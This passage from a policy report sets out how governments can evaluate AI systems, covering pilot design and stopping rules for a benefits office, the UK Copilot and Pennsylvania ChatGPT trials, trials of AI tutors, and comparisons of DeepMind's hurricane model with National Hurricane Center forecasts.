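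Next, some staff use the system on live claims while a comparison group works without it. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot lacked such a group because the model had replaced manual screening. The agency should use a lottery to decide who gets the system, or who gets it first. HM Treasury points out that this is easier with software than with, say, a new building, because the agency controls who can log in. If everyone already has the tool, the agency can draw lots for who receives training and encouragement to use it. This stage shows whether staff make better decisions with the system, but it is too small to reveal rare harms and too short to show whether staff lose their skills.

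If the live results are good enough, the office extends the system to its branches in random order. Starting with the keenest branches, as managers may prefer, would make the early results look better than the later ones. With 20 branches, five could start each quarter, which leaves some branches without the system for the first nine months as a comparison. Wider use may cause problems that a few teams could not have revealed, such as a surge in appeals or claimants learning which wording gets approved. After the last branch joins, the office can keep a comparison by having staff decide a small random share of claims without the system.

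The choice of claims matters as much as the choice of staff. Suppose staff and the system both get 2 percent of straightforward claims and 9.5 percent of difficult ones wrong. If the system handles the straightforward 60 percent and staff handle the rest, staff will appear to make errors almost five times as often as the system. The office should draw the pilot's claims at random from all those it might later give to the system, and count any that staff remove from the sample.

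### What to put in writing first

In May 2026 the UK government revised the Magenta Book, its handbook on evaluation. The new edition recommends that evaluators register their plans before they begin, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. For the live stage at the benefits office, a plan might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
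| Decision at stake | Whether to extend the system from the pilot teams to all 20 branches |
| Main outcome | Share of claims decided wrongly, judged by reviewers who don't know whether staff used AI |
| Non-inferiority margin | At most one percentage point worse than staff without AI |
| Stopping rule | Pause if six serious errors appear in the first 3,000 claims |
| Who decides | A named official who did not sponsor the project, within 30 days, with published reasons |
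| If the supplier changes the model | Run stored test cases on the new version before staff use it, and report its results separately |

The non-inferiority margin is how much worse than the manual baseline the system can perform and still be acceptable to the office. An office might accept a small margin if the system makes decisions much faster. If its only aim is greater accuracy, it should require an improvement instead. Across 2 million claims a year, a margin of one percentage point allows 20,000 more wrong decisions, and whoever approves the margin should see that number. The office should also compare later versions with the original manual baseline. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five successive versions that each used the full margin would raise the error rate from 5 to 10 percent.

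A stopping rule has to balance unnecessary pauses against missed dangers. Suppose staff make a serious error, such as wrongly cutting off a payment, in 1 claim in 1,000, so 3,000 claims would normally contain about three. If the office pauses the pilot at eight serious errors, a system no worse than staff has only about a 1 percent chance of triggering the rule, but one that makes twice as many serious errors will trigger it only about a quarter of the time. With a limit of six, those chances rise to 8 percent and 55 percent. A pause does little harm while the pilot is small, so the lower limit is usually better.

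The office should not end the pilot early just because the results look good. If it checks for success at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time the system passes, the chance of approving a system that is a point worse than staff rises from 2.5 percent to about 7 percent.

HM Treasury suggests deciding which errors count as serious through a "pre-mortem", in which participants imagine that the project has failed and propose reasons why. Naming the decision-maker matters because stopping a pilot is embarrassing. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says she knows of no politician who would enjoy announcing that an AI pilot had been a mistake. The announcement is easier for an official who can point to a limit published a year earlier.

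### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of claims the office needs depends mainly on the margin. Suppose the system is in fact exactly as accurate as staff, with 5 percent errors, and the office wants a 90 percent chance of confirming that it is less than one point worse. This chance is the test's power. The office also accepts a 2.5 percent risk of passing a system that is really a full point worse. Each group then needs:

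(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 10,000 claims

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5 percent risk and the 1.28 from the 90 percent power. The product 0.05 × 0.95 measures how much individual results vary, the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups, and 0.01 is the margin. With groups this large, the measured difference in error rates is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way. The system therefore passes if its measured error rate is less than about 0.4 points above the staff's, for example 5.3 percent against 5.0. Doubling the margin reduces the required sample to 2,500 claims per group, and halving it increases the sample to 40,000.

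The office receives 20,000 claims in about four days, so the difficulty is checking them. At 14 minutes each, the time reviewers took in the Los Angeles debt study, the checks would take about 4,700 hours.

Judging the same claims both ways, as a silent run allows, reduces this work a great deal. Claims that staff and the system both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between their error rates, so only the claims that one of them gets wrong matter. Suppose both are wrong on 3 percent of claims, only staff on another 2 percent and only the system on a further 2 percent. Each still has a 5 percent error rate, but the office needs only about 4,200 claims in total:

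(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 4,200

If the decision is yes or no, reviewers can find the difference in error rates by checking only the 4 percent of claims on which staff and the system disagree. That is about 170 claims, or 40 hours of work. They should also check a random sample of the rest so the office can estimate how often both are wrong. If staff and the system made their errors independently, the office would need about 10,000 claims, which is still half as many as two separate groups would need.

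The live stage is harder because only one decision on each claim can take effect, so the office usually needs separate groups. If it assigns claims individually, an officer who handles some with the system and some without may apply what they learn from one to the other, which makes the groups look more alike. Assigning whole teams avoids this, but claims decided by the same team tend to have similar results, so each claim provides less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per team and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 500 claims per team and a *ρ* of 0.01, each group needs about 60,000 claims from 120 teams. Few agencies have that many teams, so most would have to assign individual claims or accept a less certain answer.

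### When no serious errors appear

A pilot that finds no serious errors in 3,000 claims cannot rule out a true rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 serious errors a year across the office's 2 million claims. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the pilot would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so 1 in 1,000 is roughly the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. When a pilot finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this limit. If the pilot had found one serious error, the limit would be about 3,200 a year.

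To show that the system makes fewer than 20 serious errors a year, the office would need to check 300,000 claims and find no serious errors. A small pilot cannot do that, so the office has to look for rare failures by testing the system on difficult or invented files before it goes live, and keep counting serious errors during the rollout. Finding no serious errors in 3,000 manual decisions likewise does not show that the manual process is any safer.

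### Britain's Copilot trials

Britain's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how much a pilot's result can depend on what evaluators measure. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a three-month trial in late 2024 with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Near the end, 7,115 users answered a survey, and their estimates of the time they saved averaged 26 minutes a day. The survey offered ranges of minutes, so the evaluators used the midpoint of each range and counted the highest range as 60 minutes. If those who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 staff would be about 9 minutes a day, even if every respondent estimated correctly.

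The Department for Business and Trade took part in the trial and also studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences. About 70 percent went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked everyone to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries. Volunteers were about twice as likely as the randomly chosen staff to return a usable diary, although the two groups were similarly satisfied with Copilot.

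For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. The evaluators then made an adjustment that few surveys make. If someone discarded Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the time spent counted as a loss. Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives both sets of figures, including these:

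| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and took 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without it. In Excel, however, the Copilot users took 25 minutes, compared with 21, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7. The groups are too small for the results to be conclusive, but the Excel result contradicts the savings staff reported in their diaries.

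The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though this was not a main aim and it collected little data on it. Copilot's usage records also raise doubts about the larger trial's figure of 26 minutes saved a day. Licence holders in the department used Copilot about 1.1 times per working day on average, so each use would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure. The comparison is rough because the 26 minutes come from survey respondents in all 12 organisations, who may have used Copilot more. Still, a minister who had read only the larger report would probably buy more licences, whereas the department's report might lead them to ask first what staff had done with the time.

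The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group, surveying 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users and adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The department acknowledges that it gave out licences first come, first served, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on what staff reported. The adjustments cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as how fast staff already worked. The trial also covered only central office staff, so it provides little evidence about Jobcentres. In April 2025, nine months before publishing the evaluation, the department gave all staff a free version of Copilot, which made it harder to find a comparison group without an AI assistant.

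A fairer test would have cost little more. A department with more volunteers than licences can draw lots to decide who gets one first, and the rest get theirs three months later, so both groups consist of volunteers. The department can then compare the groups' finished work, such as letters answered or errors in a random sample of briefings, instead of asking people how much time they think they saved.

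### Pennsylvania's pilot and its expansion

Pennsylvania gave 175 volunteers in 14 state agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of OpenAI's chatbot, in a year-long pilot that ended in March 2025. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025) reports that participants estimated in an exit survey that they used it for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. The report cautions that the participants did not represent the state's workforce, and that people who had stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. One participant who used it for legal research said its answers on legal issues were "almost never correct".

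A saving of 95 minutes is about a fifth of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If staff had spent that time on similar work, a team of four could have done the work of five, and the increase would have shown up in ordinary records of finished work. The state relied on surveys, focus groups and interviews instead. The governor, Josh Shapiro, said the pilot had also helped cut the time needed to bring in a new employee by 30 days, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of that was due to ChatGPT.

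In 2026 Pennsylvania announced that more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI and another 6,500 were in training. The state's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* attributes this expansion to the success of the pilot. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by August only 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, the product the pilot had tested. Most of the others used tools that cost the state nothing extra.

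The pilot gave good enough evidence for buying the subscriptions. Each costs $25 a month, so if an hour of staff time costs $40, a subscription pays for itself by saving less than two minutes per working day. Even if staff overestimated their savings many times over, the purchase would still make sense, as long as they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

The newer uses need their own evidence. AI has scanned nearly 400,000 documents from clients for the state's human services department and flagged about 30 percent for problems such as blurriness, but that figure does not show how many flags were correct. The number of customers whose enquiries the unemployment benefits chatbot handled entirely by itself has risen by about 65 percent since its relaunch, but that count could include people who gave up.

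In *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026), Maddy Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, praises the clear metrics of the state's ChatGPT pilot and hopes other governments will copy it. The pilot did show the state where staff struggled. For example, participants had expected to use ChatGPT for six kinds of task on average but reported only half as many. Other governments could well use the same method to plan training, but it is a poor way to estimate benefits.

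### Randomised trials of AI tutors

The evidence from schools is stronger because researchers have assigned AI tools by lottery and tested what pupils learned. They report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely test scores are spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in 24 of 48 mathematics classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in those classes than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google supplied the product and helped to run the trial, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company, which did not know which pupils had used Gemini, to set and score the tests.

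The plausible range for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. The range is about two and a half times as wide as it would have been if the researchers had assigned 1,763 pupils individually, because pupils in the same class share a teacher. Pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more, so a government that hopes to help struggling pupils should not rely on the average effect.

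*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports much smaller gains from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial sessions practising on the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of pupils in ordinary remedial sessions. Earlier studies had found similar gains from Khan Academy without the AI tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly for help. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they got something wrong.

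The trial had no group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed. An agency considering a product that combines AI with ordinary software should include such a group in its pilot. The Sierra Leone trial had a similar limitation, since it compared ordinary lessons with a package of AI, shared devices and structured work in pairs.

The two trials involved different tools, pupils and teaching methods, so averaging their results would be of little use to an education ministry. The ministry would learn more by testing the tutor it wants to buy, in the kind of lesson where teachers would use it.

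The Tennessee trial also shows why an agency should choose its main outcome beforehand. In addition to the main result, Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this secondary figure is the one "I want to anchor on". Both figures can be right. A school district that buys the program for everyone in remedial classes should expect the main result of 0.06 to 0.08, because some pupils will leave the classes or practise little. It might gain 0.14 if pupils took part actively all year.

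Both suppliers changed their products during the trials. Pupils in Sierra Leone switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, and Khan Academy set its tutor to open automatically from 29 January 2026. The lottery still makes the comparison with other pupils fair, but the measured effect comes from a mixture of versions. The Sierra Leone researchers allowed the switch because a real class would also use the latest version.

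That is reasonable for a tutor working alongside a teacher, but riskier for a benefits office, where a new version could be more accurate overall but start rejecting one kind of valid claim. HM Treasury advises evaluators to specify which model they tested. The office should also record the version with every recommendation, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes. If a new version does worse on the stored cases than the plan allows, the office should keep the old one or return to a silent run.

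## AI in weather and hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) was measuring its forecasters' accuracy long before it had an AI model to test. The forecasters predict each storm's path and strength, and they publish their errors after every season. When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplied a hurricane model in 2025, NHC could score it by the same rules as its own staff.

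### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It uses the equations that govern air, heat and moisture to compute what those values will be a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period, which takes a supercomputer hours.

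An AI weather model starts from a similar estimate but uses a neural network instead of solving the equations. Developers train the network on decades of past weather, adjusting it until its predictions of the atmosphere's next state, usually six hours ahead, are close to what happened. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point. DeepMind's model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

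Physics-based and AI models both need an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and observations don't cover all of it. Forecasting centres make this estimate by taking a recent short forecast from a physics-based model and correcting it with observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ships. Most AI models start from this estimate and are trained on estimates made the same way from past observations. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that DeepMind's hurricane model starts from conditions prepared by the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An agency that shut down its physics-based system to save money would have to get starting conditions for its AI model from someone else.

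Small errors in the starting conditions grow as a forecast runs. Forecasting centres therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts (called members) for the same period with slightly different starting conditions or small changes to the model. If a hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 40 of 50 members, the estimated chance of landfall there is 80 percent.

The first AI weather models produced single forecasts, and their training favoured smoothing out extremes. Suppose a storm's winds tomorrow are equally likely to be 60 or 140 knots (a knot is about 1.15 miles per hour). A model that must give one number and is scored on its squared error does best on average by predicting 100 knots, even though that speed won't occur.

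Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how DeepMind's newer weather model avoids this. It makes small learned changes to its own network to produce an ensemble, and its developers train it to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance between members and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

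In the example, the wind will be either 60 or 140 knots. A single forecast of 100 knots scores 40 in both cases. An ensemble with one member at 60 and one at 140 scores 20, which is its average error of 40 minus half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself. Lower scores are better, so training rewards a model for showing both possibilities.

### From experiments to daily forecasts

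ECMWF, an intergovernmental centre whose physics-based model is widely considered the best in the world, put the first version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble that July. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency, followed with three systems in December 2025. AIGFS produces a single forecast, and AIGEFS produces an ensemble. HGEFS combines AIGEFS with NOAA's physics-based ensemble to form a 62-member ensemble.

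Both organisations kept running their physics-based models. NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3 percent of the computing resources of the physics-based version, so running both takes only slightly more computing than running the physics-based version alone. Large savings would require switching off the physics-based version, but then NOAA could no longer compare the two versions' forecasts.

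Running an AI weather model takes little computing power, so forecasters can also use larger ensembles. If an outcome has a 1 percent chance, a 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60 percent of the time, while about 10 members of a 1,000-member ensemble should show it. DeepMind increased its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for the 2026 hurricane season, although Local 10 reported in June that it was still unclear where the extra members would help.

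A combined ensemble such as HGEFS can be useful because the two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls them "highly complementary" for this reason. If one model places a storm 60 miles too far west and another places it 40 miles too far east, their average is 10 miles too far west. Combining models helps less when one is far worse than the other.

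### Testing DeepMind's hurricane model

Google's researchers previewed the model for NHC in March 2025 (Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*). The published tests used storms from 2023 and 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to storms' true positions than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They were about as accurate as the ensemble's 3.5-day forecasts.

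Outsiders could check such results because the company released more than two years of past predictions. Researchers at Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) evaluated the model and found it at least as skilful as the best operational models. Kate Musgrave, who led the evaluation, still wanted to confirm the results on live forecasts. Tests on past storms can't show whether a model's forecasts will arrive on time, and developers may have picked the version that happened to do best on those storms.

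NHC forecasters began seeing the model's live predictions in June 2025 and started using them as guidance that same season, once they had some experience with the model. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model gave them the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category.

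The 2025 results therefore compare AI alone with staff who could see the AI's forecasts. Nobody produced a second set of official forecasts without the AI, so the results cannot directly measure how much it helped.

### The 2025 results

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compare each forecast with the storm position and maximum wind speed that the center later determined. They score all the models in a comparison on the same set of forecasts. If a model's latest run would arrive too late for forecasters to use, they adjust its previous run to the current time and score that instead. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

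The table gives the average errors, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second. A nautical mile is 1.85 km.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind speed (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
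| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than those of the official forecasts from one to three days ahead, but this advantage was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no clear advantage in track for the first day and a half, but its errors were 27 percent smaller at four days and 22 percent smaller at five. The official forecasts of wind speed were more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, they were more accurate at 12 hours and five days, and about as accurate at other lead times.

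The five-day figures are the least certain. The Atlantic comparison has 59 five-day forecasts, but they come from at most 11 storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm often share the same mistake. A gap of 4.6 nautical miles at five days is therefore weak evidence of which of the two would do better next year.

Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind had the best track forecasts of any model for Hurricane Melissa, but that forecasters' official wind forecasts were more accurate than every model's up to four days ahead.

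### Why accounts of the season differ

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's model as only slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts, and only at shorter range. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, called the model "the best guidance we saw this year" in Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). His charts show it ahead of the official track forecasts overall.

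Much of the difference arises because Franklin combines the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, whereas the NHC report treats them separately. Averaging the report's five-day errors across both basins, weighted by the number of forecasts, gives an official error of about 143 nautical miles and a DeepMind error of about 134. DeepMind's error is 6 percent lower in the combined figures, even though it was slightly higher in the Atlantic.

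The choice of measure also affects how large DeepMind's lead appears. NHC's charts show skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple model based only on the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms moved. At three days, the simple model's average Atlantic error was 293.5 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72 percent and DeepMind 77 percent. That five-point difference means DeepMind's error was 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's.

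Claims about wind speed need more caution. Local 10 wrote in 2026 that DeepMind had beaten the official Atlantic intensity forecasts at most lead times. In the NHC report, DeepMind's Atlantic error was smaller at only three of the eight lead times. With both basins combined, the official forecasts were at least slightly better at all eight.

The simple model also helps separate the forecasters' performance from the difficulty of the season. In 2025, the year forecasters began using AI, the official five-day wind error in the Atlantic was 50 percent larger than the average for the previous five years. But the simple model's error rose by 90 percent because the storms were harder to predict, and the official forecasts' skill increased from 32 to 46 percent. A before-and-after comparison of the official errors alone would have missed this improvement. A benefits office could use a fixed simple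 rule in the same way to tell whether its claims had become harder to judge.

There is some indirect evidence that AI improved the official forecasts. NHC uses a weighted blend of models called HCCA, which did not include DeepMind's model in 2025. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) describes work to add it. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as HCCA. In 2025 alone, they were better than HCCA at every lead time except five days, and 7 percent better at three days. Forecasters may have gained that advantage from DeepMind's model, but they had also learned to give less weight to the GFS, NOAA's main physics-based model, whose hurricane forecasts that season were its worst in about 20 years.

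Many of the people who judged the model also worked with its developers. Franklin, Cangialosi, Musgrave and Hogsett co-authored DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, listed in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). This is a reason to want independent checks, which are possible because the storm data are public and Google released the model's code and weights in August 2026.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

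In 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were also more accurate than those of any other publicly available model, and up to 30 percent better than the official ones at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate. These results come from Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, as reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

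The 30 percent figure probably reflects forecasts for the Pacific more than for the Atlantic. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms in 2026, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), while the Atlantic had only 10 and no hurricane until October. DeepMind's long-range advantage in 2025 was also in the Pacific, so an emergency manager in Florida shouldn't assume that five-day forecasts there have improved by nearly a third.

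Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). It came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models initially predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecasts pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

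*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison by HurriLab, a weather company that Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. The comparison used the fair energy score, which extends the idea behind CRPS to a storm's position and removes the advantage of having more ensemble members. DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA scored far worse, with track errors more than double the five-year average. They also predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's forecasts made three days ahead were within a few hours of the actual time.

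Isaias is good evidence that a physics-based forecast is not always the safer choice, but it is only one storm. Hogsett, then at NHC, warned against judging a model by a single success or failure, and noted that traditional models had done better on some storms in 2025.

### What the average error leaves out

ECMWF's AI model shows that a system can do one part of a job very well and another poorly. In 2025, its track errors, averaged over the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, were smaller than those of NHC's forecasters, but its wind speed forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline. A government that had chosen the model for its track forecasts and then used it to decide how strong a storm to prepare for would have been misled.

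The model's grid is too coarse to represent the small core of a hurricane, and its training rewards smooth forecasts. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that the model underestimated winds by an average of almost 29 knots in 2025. ECMWF's physics-based model, which is also global, had little or no skill at predicting intensity that year either. DeepMind trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 individual storms as well as on gridded weather data, which may be why it did much better. Google says it does not fully understand how DeepMind's model predicts intensity so well at such a coarse resolution.

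Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to correct the ECMWF model's wind forecasts, without changing the model itself. On held-out storms from 2025, the average underestimate fell to about 2 knots. The typical error was about 11 knots, similar to DeepMind's. In August 2026 the correction was still a prototype and covered only the single forecast, not the ensemble.

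Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, is a harder problem because it leaves people little time to prepare. The correction cut the typical error in these cases from about 70 knots to 23, but all the systems in the study still underestimated the peak of some storms.

NHC scores predictions of rapid intensification with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

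The index leaves out cases where no rapid intensification was predicted and none occurred. Otherwise a model could score well by never predicting it, like the earlier fraud model that flags nothing. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that, by this measure, the official forecasts were better than all the models for the Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly that year. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best model for estimating the chance of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter range.

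An accurate ensemble forecast can also be overconfident. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for hurricane forecasts, surrounds each model's predicted position with a circle that should contain the storm 70 percent of the time. DeepMind's model had the best track CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, among the models with such a score, but the storm fell inside its circle less than 70 percent of the time. An official who used the circle to decide which towns were safe would underestimate the risk just outside it.

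Forecasts that change a lot are also harder to act on. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions shifted far more, which average error does not measure. NHC forecasters accept some loss of accuracy to keep changes gradual, because officials may be deciding whether to order an evacuation.

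### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model that learns from past weather may have trouble with weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this on heat, cold and wind in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

For each point on a global grid, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979 to 2017, the period covered by the AI models' training data. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points, so each record is not a separate disaster, but the records came from many regions and seasons.

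One study compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for live forecasting. Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model across all weather in 2020. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

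The AI models underestimated the severity of both record heat and record cold. Their error grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, while the physics-based model's error for temperature stayed nearly constant. The AI models also predicted too few records, so a heat-warning service that relied on them would have missed more of the events that most needed a warning.

Testing models only on extremes that occurred can favour a model that exaggerates everything, because the test leaves out days when it predicted an extreme that never came. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. They also found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, so if three AI models all forecast that a heatwave will stay below the record, their agreement is weaker evidence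 than it appears.

The study did not test newer models such as ECMWF's AIFS, NOAA's AI systems or DeepMind's ensemble models. The researchers expect ensemble models to have similar trouble with events beyond their training data, but they did not test this. They also note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

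*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests some of the newer models on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The models predicted location better than intensity, and their intensity forecasts were still biased. The test takes wind speeds from the models' general weather grids, so it does not evaluate the separate storm forecasts that DeepMind supplies to NHC. It also includes only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it cannot show how often a model predicts a hurricane that never forms.

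For now, a weather service has good reason to use AI for hurricane tracks and to keep a physics-based model for record heat. It should repeat the published record-heat test for each new AI model it considers, because forecasters are already replacing the models that were tested.

### Why forecasting was easier to test than most services

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within five days, and the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. In many public services, however, a prediction can lead to action that changes the outcome. If a child-protection model flags a family and the child stays safe after a social worker visits, nobody can tell whether the flag was wrong or the visit prevented harm. Fraud offices also seldom learn whether the claims they don't investigate were fraudulent.

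Forecasters also agreed on how to score forecasts before the AI model existed. Everyone accepts that a smaller distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions is better, even if they disagree about which lead times matter most. There is no equivalent measure for a public chatbot's answers, which can be correct but incomplete or impossible to understand. An agency has to write its own scoring guide and get claimants' advocates, staff and suppliers to accept it before they see any results.

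Public archives let outsiders repeat the hurricane comparisons and notice that two accounts of a season had combined the storms differently. Welfare and medical records can't be published this way, as the journalists investigating Amsterdam's model found. An agency could instead publish its scoring method and error counts, and let independent auditors run the tests inside its systems.

Finally, weather services can run the old and new systems side by side at little extra cost. In a benefits office, staff are the old system, so a similar comparison requires paying people to decide a random share of claims without the AI. Even NHC did not have its forecasters make some forecasts without DeepMind's model for comparison once they began using it.

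Some everyday government tasks have most of the advantages of weather forecasting. For example, agencies predict how many people will call a helpline next week, how many patients will arrive at a hospital or how much electricity public buildings will use. They soon learn how accurate each prediction was, usually have past forecasts to compare an AI model against, and can run the model for months before anyone relies on it.

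## Turning forecasts into disaster warnings

A flood forecast protects people only if an official acts on it and those in danger hear about it in time to move. A better forecast may save few lives if a later step fails, so a government that wants to use AI in disaster warning has to test every step, including those that involve no AI.

### The steps from observation to response

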